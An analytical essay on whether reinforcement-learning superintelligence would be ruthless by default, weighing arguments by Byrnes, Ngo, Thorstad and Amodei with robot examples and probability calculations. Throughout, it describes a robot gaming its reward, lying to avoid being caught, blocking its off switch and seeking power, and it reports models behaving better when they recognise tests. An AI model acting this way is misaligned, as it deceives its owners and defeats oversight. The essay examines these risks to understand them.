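# Is there a positive reason to expect a powerful reinforcement learning agent to be ruthless, and what evidence could establish it?

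## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. The machine acts and receives a number called the reward, and the training process changes the machine so that actions followed by higher reward become more likely. Buffet, Pietquin and Weng (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning*, list board games, video games and autonomous vehicles among the areas where it has worked well. AI safety is the field that studies how advanced AI could do harm and how to prevent it. Some researchers in this field expect a very capable agent trained by reinforcement learning to be ruthless, meaning that people and rules would matter to it only so far as they served its own ends. Other researchers see no reason to make such a specific prediction.

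In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Steven Byrnes (2026) presents the dispute as a dialogue between himself and an invented optimist. (ASI is artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than people.) The optimist calls ruthlessness "a very specific and strange thing to expect" and demands a positive reason for it, meaning a consideration that makes ruthlessness more probable, not just the lack of a proof of safety. Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies brain-like AI, agrees that the expectation is specific and strange. A randomly chosen thing would almost certainly not be ruthless, and knowing that it is an AI adds little, since the term covers route-finding programs as well as chatbots. So whichever side has the burden of proof, Byrnes's case has to rest on how one family of algorithms works.

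### How a reinforcement learning agent chooses

Suppose the owner of a household robot carries a remote control with one button, marked "approve". The robot's reward function, the rule that turns events into a number for the learning algorithm, is a single line of code that returns 1 whenever the button goes down and 0 otherwise. The programmer hopes for clean floors and a contented owner, but neither appears in the code.

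The robot's policy is its rule for choosing actions. Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes it as a function π that gives each available action a probability in each state. In the state "juice on the kitchen floor, owner next door", an untrained robot might mop with probability 0.3, pull the rug over the puddle with probability 0.1, and otherwise stand still. Training adjusts these probabilities to raise the return, which is the sum of rewards over time. Later rewards are usually discounted, which makes the return r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₖ is the reward k steps from now and γ is a number between 0 and 1.

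The value function estimates the return that the robot can expect from a given state, or from a given action in that state. In an invented example, mopping takes ten steps and earns a press nine times in ten, while using the rug takes two steps and earns a press six times in ten, because the owner sometimes notices the lump. With γ = 0.9, and counting only that one press, mopping is worth 0.9 × 0.9¹⁰, about 0.31, and the rug is worth more, at 0.6 × 0.9², about 0.49. With γ = 0.99, mopping is worth more, at 0.81 to the rug's 0.59. Whether the owner gets a clean floor therefore depends on γ, which the programmer may have chosen for unrelated reasons, and neither calculation includes the juice itself.

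An actor-critic agent learns a policy and a value function side by side. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) calls the policy the actor and the value function the critic. One common way to train the critic is to move its estimate V(s), after each step, a small fraction α of the way toward r + γV(s′), which is the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. If the critic had valued the rug-covered floor at 0.2, and the owner then presses the button for a reward of 1 and the episode ends, an α of 0.1 raises the estimate to 0.2 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.28. The actor then shifts in the direction the critic indicates, as *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020) describes, and the agent becomes a little more likely to use the rug next time. The critic matters especially in new situations, where no reward has come yet and the agent has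 only the critic's estimate to go on.

So far the robot has to discover the rug trick by accident before it can learn it, but model-based planning removes that need. The robot learns a model of the world, uses it to predict the results of actions it has never taken, and picks the plan whose predicted result scores best. A robot with a decent model of its owner could work out, without trying either, that a closed kitchen door keeps her from seeing the floor or that its own gripper can press the button. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) covers value-based, policy-based and model-based methods in separate chapters, but one agent can combine them, as the agent that worries Byrnes does. Such an agent is called consequentialist because it selects actions by their expected results. The term doesn't refer here to the ethical theory of the same name.

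### Imitation and verifiable rewards

The owner could also get a competent robot without a button. An engineer films housekeepers for thousands of hours, trains a system to predict what a housekeeper would do next in each situation, and has the robot do that. With this method, called imitative learning, the robot mops because housekeepers mop. If one housekeeper in fifty hides a spill under the rug, a well-trained imitator does so about one time in fifty, and nothing in its training raises that rate if hiding spills turns out to be effective.

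Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind today's chatbots, first learn to predict the next piece of text in a huge body of mostly human writing. This stage is called pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning then trains them in the same way on chosen examples. Developers then add reinforcement learning. In one version, the reward comes from people's preferences, usually through a second model trained to predict them. *Tulu 3* (2024) named another version reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR). It keeps the training objective of the preference method but replaces the preference model with a verification function, which checks, for example, whether the answer to a math problem is right.

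In the kitchen example, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) would replace the owner's rating with a reading from a moisture sensor, which flattery can't influence. But the open floor could test dry while there is still juice under the rug. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, makes the general point that verifiable rewards usually capture only a narrow notion of quality. They suit mathematics and programming, where a program can often check the answer.

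### What "ruthless" means

Byrnes's dialogue describes an agent that would lie, cheat and steal whenever that was to its advantage, and would not care whether anyone, including its own programmers, lived or died. A ruthless agent has no intrinsic concern for others or for norms, and respects them only when that serves its own goals. It need not be cruel or angry, and it may be very pleasant to be around. For example, a ruthless robot would fetch its owner's medicine every morning if doing so led to button presses.

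Ruthlessness is defined here as a lack of concern, so people are wrong to be reassured that a robot makes mistakes, has mixed goals or wants something other than reward. A robot that misses its button press because it forgot that rugs soak through has planned badly, which doesn't show any concern for its owner. It can want button presses, a full battery and neatly stacked plates without caring about the owner's safety. It can also want something other than the reward. If a smile came before every press in training, the critic may have learned to score smiles highly, and the robot may keep pursuing smiles after someone disconnects the button. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization, where an agent in a new situation competently pursues a goal that coincided with the intended one only during training. A robot that wants smiles for their own sake is no kinder than one that wants presses.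 Byrnes gives a similar example in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, where someone secretly rewards a robot on noticing that it follows the rules. He predicts that the robot would come to want to be noticed following the rules, and would be deceptive underneath.

The robot also fails to meet this definition of ruthlessness if its goals include even a modest concern for its owner that does not depend on presses. It might still be dangerous, since a stronger goal can outweigh that concern.

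### What "by default" means

Byrnes uses "by default" to mean "unless someone invents techniques that don't yet exist." His claim is therefore about the state of engineering at a given date, not the essence of intelligence, which he says is above his pay grade. He thinks human brains also run on reinforcement learning and planning, and that evolution supplied the social instincts that keep most people from being ruthless. His claim allows that someone might build a kind reinforcement learning agent one day, so describing such an agent doesn't refute it. A critic would need a method available now that produces real concern for others, or evidence that ordinary training already does.

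The phrase also implies a forecast about which reward functions programmers will write. In *6 reasons* Byrnes writes that almost all agents in the reinforcement learning literature have behaviorist reward functions, which depend on outward behavior and its effects and not on what the agent is thinking. The approve button is an example, since it gives the same reward whether the agent mops the floor out of kindness or calculation. Byrnes suspects that the human reward system responds partly to a person's own thoughts about what others would approve of, but he adds that nobody knows how to write a reward function like that for an AI.

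### Four claims of rising strength

People on both sides slide between four predictions about a powerful reinforcement learning agent:

1. Exploitation: it exploits its objective, scoring well in ways the designer did not intend. Researchers call this specification gaming. The robot uses the rug.
2. Indifference: it gives no weight of its own to harm. The robot would leave its owner on a slippery floor if that cost no presses.
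3. Power-seeking: it acquires resources, influence or protection from interference because these help with its goals. The robot takes the remote control and blocks access to its off switch.
4. Catastrophic power-seeking: it does so to a degree that, if it succeeded, would permanently strip humanity of control.

Evidence for one of these is not by itself evidence for the next. A salesman who loves his customers may still game a quota, and a robot with some concern for its owner might hide juice but refuse to do anything that could break her hip. Very simple programs exploit loopholes too, and if a program has no representation of people, its exploits are hardly evidence of whether it would spare them. Exploitation starts to be evidence of indifference when the agent could foresee the harm and had a decent alternative, but went ahead anyway.

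Indifference can also have limited consequences. Byrnes is happy for ruthless agents to play chess or design chips. A robot whose goals extend only to this afternoon's presses may have little use for power, even if it is indifferent to its owner.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes the upper steps most carefully. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with many different final goals would find the same means useful, such as resources and survival. Thorstad splits it into three claims. Goal Realization is only the claim that certain things would raise the chance of success for a wide range of goals. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is the claim that they would pursue them far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Thorstad gives the example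 that money would help with many of his goals and he hopes to be paid every month, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it. He adds that most people find the idea of ruling the world unappealing.

Thorstad refrains from robbing a bank because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law, which a ruthless agent does not. His example works well against anyone who infers power-seeking from the usefulness of power alone, but it is much weaker against someone who has already established that the agent is indifferent to those values, since only risk, the resources required and the limits of its goals would then restrain it. The case for ruthlessness therefore depends largely on the step from exploitation to indifference, which arguments about power cannot establish.

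Catastrophe does not require indifference either. Thorstad describes "rapid swamping", in which an agent counts human disempowerment as bad but values something else so strongly that achievable amounts of it outweigh the loss. Such an agent need not be ruthless by the definition above. Showing that reinforcement learning leaves a trace of concern in an agent would therefore answer Byrnes on ruthlessness, but it would not show that the agent is safe.

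### Which systems the claim covers, and who disputes it

Byrnes is mainly concerned with actor-critic agents that get their competence from reinforcement learning and from planning with a learned model. He has in mind machines that could, on their own, found companies and run them for years, or open new fields of science. He treats current language models separately because he thinks their abilities come almost entirely from imitating humans who are mostly not ruthless.

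That boundary is a matter of degree. In *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (2026), Byrnes estimates that even if RLVR took half of all training compute, it might supply only 0.01 percent of the information that training puts into the model. He concedes that several of the experiments he cites are old by the standards of the field and used open models instead of the most advanced ones. One reader objected that a small amount of information could still determine what matters most, such as a model's goals and dispositions, and Byrnes replied that he broadly agreed. The objection is a good one, because the amount of information is weak evidence about a model's character. Byrnes also expects RLVR to dilute any niceness a model learned from human text, so the behavior of language models has some bearing on his claim, and will have more as developers rely more on reinforcement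 learning.

Byrnes is among those who expect the present path to lead to ruthless superintelligence unless there is a technical breakthrough. He contrasts this camp with a larger, less pessimistic one, which he describes in what he admits is a caricature. Its members put the chance of human extinction from AI between 5 and 50 percent, and regard ruthless superintelligence as an odd hypothetical or as the product of a competitive race, careless programmers or bad actors. One commenter on the dialogue gave a hopeful view in more detail, saying that advanced systems built from language models could pursue goals much as humans do, and that continued training in good character would more likely than not keep them decent.

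Philosophical critics mostly target the claim about power-seeking. Thorstad argues that none of the leading defenses of instrumental convergence establishes the catastrophic version. Tarsney (2025) argues in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that the thesis contains at least some truth but may have little predictive value, because one cannot always tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing its goals. Tarsney finds it more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Rhyss, Helena Ward and Jen Semler (2025) deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. If they are right, a robot whose goal today is button presses could let its owner retrain it tomorrow without being irrational.

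## Who has to prove what

This dispute involves two questions about proof, and people often answer one when asked the other. The epistemic question is how likely a powerful reinforcement learning agent is to be ruthless, and what evidence should change that estimate. The practical question is who must show what before anyone builds or releases such an agent. Suppose a dinner guest tells the owner of a household robot that it would leave her lying on the floor if helping her meant losing a button press. The guest should give her a reason to believe this. But even if he has none, she may reasonably want the manufacturer to show that the robot is safe before it starts carrying her down the stairs.

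Byrnes accepts the burden of proof. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, an optimist he invented tells him that he can't call an unprecedented belief the "default" and leave everyone else to refute it. Byrnes doesn't dispute this and goes on to give an argument about algorithms. Others who share his worry have put the burden on the optimists.

### An argument over the default

The AI researcher Richard Ngo argues in *Distinguishing claims about training vs deployment* that the older arguments for AI risk are about which minds are possible, but should be about which minds training is likely to produce. His main example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit on what it could ultimately want. Ngo calls this a fairly weak claim.

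One commenter defended the older arguments by saying they had refuted the popular beliefs that a smarter AI would be good because it could work out what was right, and that an AI would hurt people only if it hated them or someone had programmed it to kill. Ngo answered that this was too big a jump from "other people are wrong" to "the arguments for AI risk are right".

The commenter then asked Ngo to imagine a many-sided die, loaded in an unknown way. A player who first thinks that one symbol brings disaster, and then learns that every symbol but one does, should now expect disaster, even though the sides aren't equally likely. Ngo replied that the process of building things picks out a small part of what is possible, and he borrowed an example from Ben Garfinkel, another writer on AI risk. Almost all possible ways of assembling a car would leave it without a steering wheel, but we can infer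 very little from that about the cars people actually build.

Garfinkel's example shows that counting possibilities is not enough, but it doesn't show that AI developers are in the same position as car makers. Car makers know how to fit a steering wheel and can see whether it is there. It is disputed whether ordinary training gives an agent concern for people, and whether anyone could tell if it had.

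The commenter's last comparison was with the farthest Earth-sized planet in the galaxy. We can be confident that its surface does not match a map of Earth, even though planets are not random draws from all possible maps, and even though the one such planet we have seen does match. The commenter concluded that people who expect AI to turn out well without special effort must prove their case. Ngo called this circular. He wrote that nobody understands the space of goals well enough to say that everything outside a very small region leads to disaster. He thought the commenter had assumed that goals are unbounded by default, meaning that more resources would always serve them further, and had then concluded that bounded goals are hard to get. Ngo pointed out that he could want to put a strawberry on a plate and do nothing else. The commenter denied that the argument was circular but admitted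 "a good chance" of being wrong, and welcomed the field's move away from burdens of proof toward more rigorous understanding.

Ngo's argument is the stronger one in this exchange. The planet example is persuasive because coastlines depend on a vast number of accidents. Applying it to AI requires knowing that concern for people depends on similarly many accidents and that nothing in training corrects for them. That may be true, but the argument was supposed to establish it. The commenter also wrote that someone whose prior (the probability held before seeing the evidence) already makes AI takeover the default is justified, given that prior, in expecting it. This is correct, but it gives people with a different prior no reason to expect takeover.

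Ngo, though, suggested that a person ignorant about AI should start from the record of earlier technology, where "we build things that do what we want". The commenter called this "reference class tennis" and argued that AI could equally be grouped with new invasive species, which displace existing species, or with new technologies that worked as intended but had harmful side effects.

### Where the starting probability comes from

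A reference class is a group of cases used to make a first estimate about a new case. Byrnes's optimist takes random minds as the reference class and says there is no reason to expect one to be ruthless. Byrnes objects that "Minds don't just appear out of nowhere" and asks how anyone would pick one at random.

His question exposes a mathematical gap, because "a random robot" has no probability of being indifferent to its owner until someone says how robots get their concerns. Suppose a household robot could care about four things: button presses, its battery, stacked plates and its owner's welfare. If each robot gets exactly one of these concerns, with equal chances, three robots in four care nothing for the owner. If a separate coin flip decides whether a robot has each concern, the share is half. If the list grows to a thousand items because we add every spoon and cushion in the house,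 the share rises to 99.9 percent under the one-concern rule but stays at half under the coin-flip rule.

The optimist and the commenter under Ngo's post both assume a process of this kind without naming it, and they reach opposite conclusions. The optimist thinks ruthlessness is improbable because they see it as one odd personality among countless possible ones, while the commenter thinks danger is probable because they see safety as one narrow target in a huge space. No one can put a number on either probability until someone specifies a process that produces minds.

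For an AI, the process is a training recipe. If engineers fixed the algorithm, the reward function, the tasks and the amount of training, and ran the recipe a thousand times from different random starting points, the share of ruthless agents would be a well-defined probability. Nobody can do this yet for agents that could run companies on their own for years, so people estimate the share from cases that resemble such agents in some respects.

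The optimist prefers to cite humans and language models, very few of which are ruthless. How strongly this supports optimism depends on how many independent cases they count as. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for sparse data, gives a probability of 1/(n + 2) that the next case will be ruthless after n independent cases that were not. If eight billion people count as independent cases, the chance that the next mind will be ruthless is about one in eight billion. But those people share one evolved brain design, and language models learned from human text. If they all count as a single case, the chance is one in three, and if humans and language models count as two cases, it is one in four. Byrnes would reject humans and language models as a reference class for the agents he has in mind. He says that expecting those agents to resemble language models because both are AI is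 like expecting a frogfish to resemble a human because both are animals.

Byrnes points instead to earlier reinforcement learning agents and planning programs. He says people who worked on them before language models became dominant would report that such programs are ruthless by default when they work at all. These programs have the right kind of algorithm, but many had no concept of a person. A chess program lacks concern for its opponent in the same way a pocket calculator does. So if nearly all such programs were ruthless, that would follow partly from the definition of "ruthless", and we couldn't infer from it what a similar algorithm does once it understands people well.

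### What a prior of 1 percent demands

Suppose someone weighs these classes and starts with a 1 percent probability of ruthlessness, or odds of 1 to 99. Under Bayes's rule, those odds are multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the agent is ruthless than if it is not. Reaching even odds therefore requires a likelihood ratio of 99, and reaching 90 percent requires a ratio of 891.

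If the prior probability that an agent is ruthless is 1 percent, a single test result may not raise it much. For example, a test might give an agent the chance to lie to its operator for a reward. If ruthless agents would lie nine times in ten and other agents three times in ten, a lie has a likelihood ratio of 3 and raises the probability from 1 percent to about 2.9 percent. Five independent results of this kind would multiply the odds by 243 and raise the probability to about 71 percent. But five versions of the same test on the same model are not independent, and may provide little more evidence than one.

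Someone who started at 50 percent would reach 75 percent after seeing a single lie. Two careful readers can therefore agree about what an experiment showed and still disagree about whether ruthlessness is likely. They would do better to argue about the reference class they took their priors from, or about the likelihood ratio.

Arguments, like other evidence, have likelihood ratios. If people can construct a convincing argument for a false claim almost as easily as for a true one, hearing such an argument should barely change anyone's mind.

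### Amodei's complaint

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, thinks pessimists overrate stories of this sort. His January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, summarizes their argument that a model trained to reach many goals in many environments will learn that gaining power helps with nearly all of them. The model will then generalize this lesson and seek power in the real world too, at the expense of humans. Amodei objects that people who think this makes disaster inevitable mistake "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" for "definitive proof".

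He gives two reasons. The first comes from experience. He writes that people who don't build AI systems every day badly underestimate how easily clean-sounding stories turn out to be wrong, especially stories about how a model will generalize from its training. The second is that the argument depends on a hidden assumption that a model pursues a single narrow goal in a purely consequentialist way. He says Anthropic's researchers have found that models are messier than this and inherit a wide range of humanlike motivations from pretraining.

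Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, calls this account of the pessimists a strawman. He quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, who says that an agent that wants paperclips and staples, or a hundred different things, leads to the same result as one that wants only paperclips. The single goal just makes the example easier to explain. Mowshowitz adds that power is useful for any goal it doesn't directly conflict with, and that even an agent guided by virtues or rules would see reasons to acquire it. He also expects a sufficiently advanced AI to outgrow the psychological complexity of present models.

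Yudkowsky's point answers Amodei's objection if Amodei means only that models have many goals, because the number of goals doesn't matter. But Amodei also says that the motivations are humanlike, and human motivations usually include some concern for other people. Yudkowsky's list, which runs from paperclips to giant mechanical clocks, doesn't include people. Giving an agent concern for its owner makes it less ruthless by the definition used here, while giving it a desire for staples doesn't. That concern might not survive further training and growing ability. Mowshowitz asserts that the complexity of the motivations would disappear, but gives little evidence.

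The phrase "definitive proof" also limits the complaint, which applies mainly to people who say that catastrophe is inevitable. Thorstad similarly asks that strong claims have strong arguments. Byrnes makes a weaker claim, about known techniques only, and gives a mechanism that critics can examine. Amodei also expects powerful AI to resemble today's language models in form, but Byrnes does not. So Amodei's experience with language models is stronger evidence against a general theory of AI than against Byrnes's narrower one.

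Amodei considers misalignment, meaning AI with goals its makers did not intend, a real risk, because models already behave in many strange ways and some of that behavior could become persistent and destructive. He denies that misalignment is inevitable "or even probable, from first principles". He says that a credible risk is enough for Anthropic to pay "quite significant costs", but that laws also impose costs on companies that don't believe in the danger and may be right. He therefore supports transparency laws now and wants stronger rules to wait for stronger evidence.

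Mowshowitz quotes a harsher reading by the critic Harlan Stewart, who accuses the AI industry of reversing the burden of proof. Stewart thinks developers should have to demonstrate that their project will not destroy the world. Instead, he says, they ask for definitive proof that it will before they change course. The accusation is unfair to Amodei if it means he would do nothing without proof. It is a stronger objection to his reason for going slowly on laws, which is that he worries about forcing costs on unwilling companies. A company that releases a dangerous agent also forces a risk on people who never agreed to it.

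### When precaution makes sense without proof

The practical decision whether to release an agent depends on how much harm each possible mistake would do and how likely it is. Suppose releasing a ruthless agent would do 1,000 units of harm, and delaying a harmless one would do 10. If p is the probability that the agent is ruthless, the expected harm is 1,000p from releasing it and 10(1 − p) from delaying it. Delay is better when p is above 10/1,010, or just under 1 percent.

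At a probability of 2 percent, for instance, the expected loss is 20 units from release and 9.8 from delay. The decision maker should therefore delay, even while believing that the agent is almost certainly not ruthless. The starting figure of 1 percent, which puts the odds at 99 to 1 against ruthlessness, is already enough to favor delay.

A claim can therefore call for precaution even when it is far from proven. But a company's precautions are not evidence for the claim beyond whatever evidence prompted them. Amodei's willingness to spend money on a credible risk is no reason to think ruthlessness is likely, just as buying fire insurance doesn't show that a house will burn down.

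The threshold depends on the losses assumed. If delay loses 200 units, perhaps because the agent would have found useful medicines, the threshold rises from about 1 percent to about 17 percent. Amodei's caution about laws fits this pattern, since a needless rule can do more damage when it binds a whole industry. He warns of "safety theater", where companies spend time on tests that don't improve safety.

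The calculation so far assumes that delay prevents the whole loss. If the extra time went into a test that caught only one ruthless agent in five, delay would save 200p instead of 1,000p, and the threshold would be nearly 5 percent. If the test caught none, delay would be worthless whatever the value of p.

A tiny probability of human extinction is not enough on its own to justify delay, even if we treat extinction as a practically unlimited loss, as some people do. The delay itself could usually end in catastrophe too, for example by letting a more careless developer build the agent first. Deciding whether to delay therefore still requires estimating how likely each catastrophe is, including how likely the agent is to be ruthless.

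### Mistakes that shift the burden

The word "default" often shifts the burden of proof without anyone noticing. "AI is dangerous by default" can mean that known techniques would produce a dangerous AI, which is Byrnes's sense. It can also mean that a person who knows nothing about AI should expect danger, as the commenter under Ngo's post believed. A third meaning is that nobody may release an AI without evidence that it is safe. An argument for one of these claims does not establish the other two. Optimists make the same mistake when they treat harmlessness as the natural state of a machine. Amodei describes people who see no more reason to fear a murderous AI than a murderous Roomba, because they think the impulse has nowhere to come from. He replies that AI systems have already deceived, blackmailed and behaved in other ways their makers did not ask for.

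People also misread a failure to find something, which is evidence of absence only if the search would probably have found it. Suppose a robot has a 10 percent chance of being ruthless and passes a week of safety tests that a robot with real concern for its owner would always pass. If half of all ruthless robots would have failed, the probability that this one is ruthless drops to about 5.3 percent. If only one in twenty would have failed, it drops to about 9.5 percent. If every ruthless robot can tell when it is being tested and behaves well until the test ends, the probability stays at 10 percent.

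Language models already pose this problem. Amodei reports that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 could recognize that it was being tested in some of its pre-release evaluations. When researchers altered a test model's internal workings so that it believed it was not being evaluated, it behaved worse. If a model can recognize tests, its good behavior in them is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, though it is still some evidence if some ruthless models would have misbehaved anyway.

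Pessimists can make the opposite error by treating every failed test as proof of danger and every passed test as concealment. They are then no longer using the tests as evidence, because if a failure would have raised the probability of ruthlessness, a pass must lower it at least a little. Similarly, Ngo warned that a lack of good counterarguments to the early case for AI risk was not strong evidence for that case, since good criticisms often take a while to emerge.

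Byrnes's optimist complains that Byrnes has no evidence, and Byrnes answers that there is "no evidence either way", at least from direct observation. Nobody has yet built the superintelligent agent he describes, so nobody could have seen it behave well or badly. The lack of such observations favors neither side and doesn't change the starting probability taken from the reference class.

Finally, both sides sometimes ask for certainty, which implies an extreme view of how much worse one mistake is than the other. A company that will not delay release unless it is 99 percent certain the agent is ruthless is acting as if a needless delay were 99 times as bad as releasing a ruthless agent. A critic who would forbid release until the risk fell below one in a million is acting as if a wrong release were about a million times as bad as a needless delay. That ratio would be absurd for a robot that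 could at worst break someone's hip, but it may be reasonable for an agent that could permanently take control from humanity.

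## Checking the argument from how an agent solves hard problems

Byrnes's reason for expecting ruthlessness starts from what a very capable AI would be able to do. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, he asks how a machine could find the actions needed to build a company or open a new field of science. He argues that any workable answer leads to a ruthless agent. Written out as premises, the argument is:

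1. An AI that can found and run companies for years, or invent new sciences, does things that random actions would almost never achieve.
2. Something must explain how it finds those actions.
3. Only two explanations work in practice. Either the AI searches for actions that bring about what it wants, which Byrnes calls consequentialism, or it imitates humans.
4. Imitation can't take an AI far beyond the human data it learned from.
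5. Searching for whatever maximizes an objective makes an agent ruthless unless something prevents it.
6. Nobody yet knows how to prevent it.

If all six claims are true, superintelligence will be ruthless by default, whether it develops from language models or from some new design. A powerful reinforcement learning agent already gets its abilities from search, so the argument about it depends on the claims that search makes agents ruthless and that nobody can prevent this. Whether developers could reach superintelligence by a safer route depends on the claims about imitation.

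### What competence explains

Suppose founding a company takes 200 decisions, and a random choice is good enough half the time. The chance of getting all of them right at random is 1 in 2²⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10⁶⁰. Byrnes is right that nobody should attribute such success to luck.

But suppose also that only one successful plan in a hundred avoids lying to anyone. The chance of picking a successful and honest plan at random is then about 1 in 10⁶², which is like adding seven decisions to the original 200. A search that can overcome odds of 10⁶⁰ to one could probably overcome odds a hundred times longer. So an AI's success in business shows that it selects its actions very well, but not whether it rejects the dishonest ones. To conclude that a competent agent will be ruthless, Byrnes needs a separate claim about what search does to an objective.

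### From a mild objective to a ruthless one

Byrnes calls reinforcement learning and planning algorithms "ruthless-ifiers" because they turn harmless-sounding objectives into alarming ones. In one of his examples, the objective is for the human to be happy. A person given this objective might cook dinner, but a planner compares every plan it can come up with and picks the one most likely to make the human happy, which might be to drug her by force. The planner can choose this plan without being wrong about what will make her happy, because its objective includes no penalty for force.

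In his other example, "it's bad to lie" turns into "it's bad to get caught lying". The reason this time is that a trainer can only punish lies that somebody notices. Suppose the household robot has broken a vase, and its owner now has a "scold" button worth −2 as well as the "approve" button worth 1. Confessing has an expected reward of 0.4, because she is sometimes forgiving. Blaming the cat earns 1 if she believes it and −2 if she finds out. If she finds out with probability q, the lie has an expected reward of 1 − 3q, which is more than 0.4 whenever q is below 0.2. A robot that can plan might also lower q by shutting the cat in the room with the broken pieces.

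A robot that disliked lying for its own sake would subtract a further amount, c, from the value of a lie, whether or not anyone found out. If c were 0.7, even a lie that was certain to go undiscovered would be worth only 0.3, and the robot would confess. In these terms, Byrnes predicts that training with known methods leaves c at about zero.

One commenter doubted that calculating liars would do so well. An agent that keeps looking for chances to cheat in secret might earn less reward than one that just follows the rules if those chances are rare and the punishment is severe, and keeping up a false story takes mental effort. Byrnes replied that people easily keep two stories straight when they discuss a television show's plot and then its actors. He thinks that lying tires people emotionally but that this wouldn't affect a ruthless agent, and that a superintelligence could work out what its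 overseers were looking for.

His reply makes it plausible that a very capable agent could lie well, but it doesn't show that training would produce a liar. If the owner caught every lie during training, a robot with c = 0.7 and a robot with c = 0 would both learn to confess and would earn the same reward. Byrnes says that the pressure from training would "at best be neutral" between scheming and real honesty, though he thinks it would probably favor scheming. If it were neutral, the outcome would depend on other things, including what the agent was like before reinforcement learning, which would matter a great deal for an agent that began as a language model.

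### Can a planner value honesty?

Another commenter pointed out that a planning agent scores its own predictions, never the world directly, using a learned evaluation V(z), where z is the agent's internal description of a situation. If that description includes concepts such as loyalty, honesty and promise-keeping, V could give them weight. The robot might then consider thousands of ways to please its owner and reject every one that it recognized as a lie, so search over outcomes doesn't imply indifference.

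The same commenter also saw a problem with this. The more plans the robot searches, the more likely it is to find one that scores well on its concept of honesty without being honest. Suppose it mistakes one dishonest plan in 10,000 for an honest one. If it considers ten dishonest plans, it has about a 0.1 percent chance of misjudging any of them, but if it considers a million, it will misjudge about a hundred. Deceiving people often helps achieve a goal, so those hundred are also likely to score well on everything else, and one of them may well get the highest score overall.

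Planners have this trouble with ordinary facts too. If the robot overestimates how much weight a glue can hold, its search will favor shelves held up by that glue. Any agent that works in the real world must learn to distrust plans that look good only because of a strange prediction. The commenter suggested that the techniques for this might also let us give agents robust social goals. This is a good suggestion, because making agents more capable would then also help make them safer. But the robot will get much better feedback about glue than about honesty. A shelf falls when the glue fails, but nothing similar happens when a lie goes undiscovered, so the robot can keep misclassifying such lies.

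Even a real aversion to lying might not last. Another discussion, under *Foom & Doom 2*, concerns "impure consequentialism", where an agent's preferences aren't all about future outcomes. For example, a robot might refuse to lie even when one lie would prevent ten others. One commenter was most sympathetic to the argument that such an agent would become a pure consequentialist as it reflected. If so, the robot might give up its rule against lying. It could still care about its owner, because her being alive and well is a future outcome. The argument is therefore a stronger reason to doubt that an agent would keep its rules than to doubt that it would keep caring about others.

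### Are search and imitation the only explanations?

A commenter asked where Byrnes had argued that there were only two explanations. Byrnes conceded that programs written by hand can also do impressive things, but he doesn't expect them to reach superintelligence. He added that if some other approach looked likely to reach it, many people would be working on that approach and he would have heard about it.

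This is decent evidence about the methods people know today, but Byrnes expects superintelligence to come from a method that nobody has invented yet. His prediction therefore allows for inventions that make AI more capable but not for ones that make it kind. His reason is a guess that people put perhaps a thousand times more money and effort into making reinforcement learning agents powerful than into making them safe. But an invention meant to improve capability, such as a better planning method, could also change an agent's character.

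The commenter proposed several alternatives. One was bootstrapping, where a model with roughly human intelligence thinks for a very long time, developers train it on its best and most decent writing, and the cycle repeats. Byrnes answered that some of this writing would be wrong, and that training on it would make the model more confident in its errors. The next round would build on those errors, and after enough rounds the model would get dumber.

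How serious this is depends on how well the writing is checked. Suppose each new idea builds on the one before, and one idea in a hundred contains an error. Without checking, the chance that a chain of 500 ideas has no errors is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7 percent. If a checker catches 99 percent of the errors, the chance that none remain rises to about 95 percent. So Byrnes's objection shows that bootstrapping needs a reliable check, and that someone has to say what the check would be, but it doesn't rule bootstrapping out.

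A second rival was a scaffold, meaning a conventional program that calls language models at many points and stores their notes. Byrnes doubts that a model could master a whole new science from notes in its context window, the text it can take into account at one time. Another commenter thought that competent adults who forgot everything after an hour could still invent almost anything by taking obsessive notes. Byrnes asked the commenter to imagine a series of such people living a century before linear algebra, the mathematics of vectors and matrices, who each get one hour and can leave notes for the next. He thinks none of them would learn enough of the existing concepts to add to them, however good the notes were. The example is convincing about people. Whether it applies to language models depends on how much new, interconnected material a model can learn to use from text alone, which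 researchers can measure.

The commenter who had defended character training made a third suggestion, that people often change their minds because something surprised them, and that this seems to be neither imitation nor a dangerous kind of consequentialism. Byrnes agreed that people update their beliefs this way, but said that his two explanations were about how an agent chooses actions. If juice soaks through the rug, the surprised robot learns something about rugs, but it still needs some way to decide whether to mop. This is a good answer, though it means that much of an agent's competence, namely its knowledge of the world, can come from a process that has nothing to do with ruthlessness.

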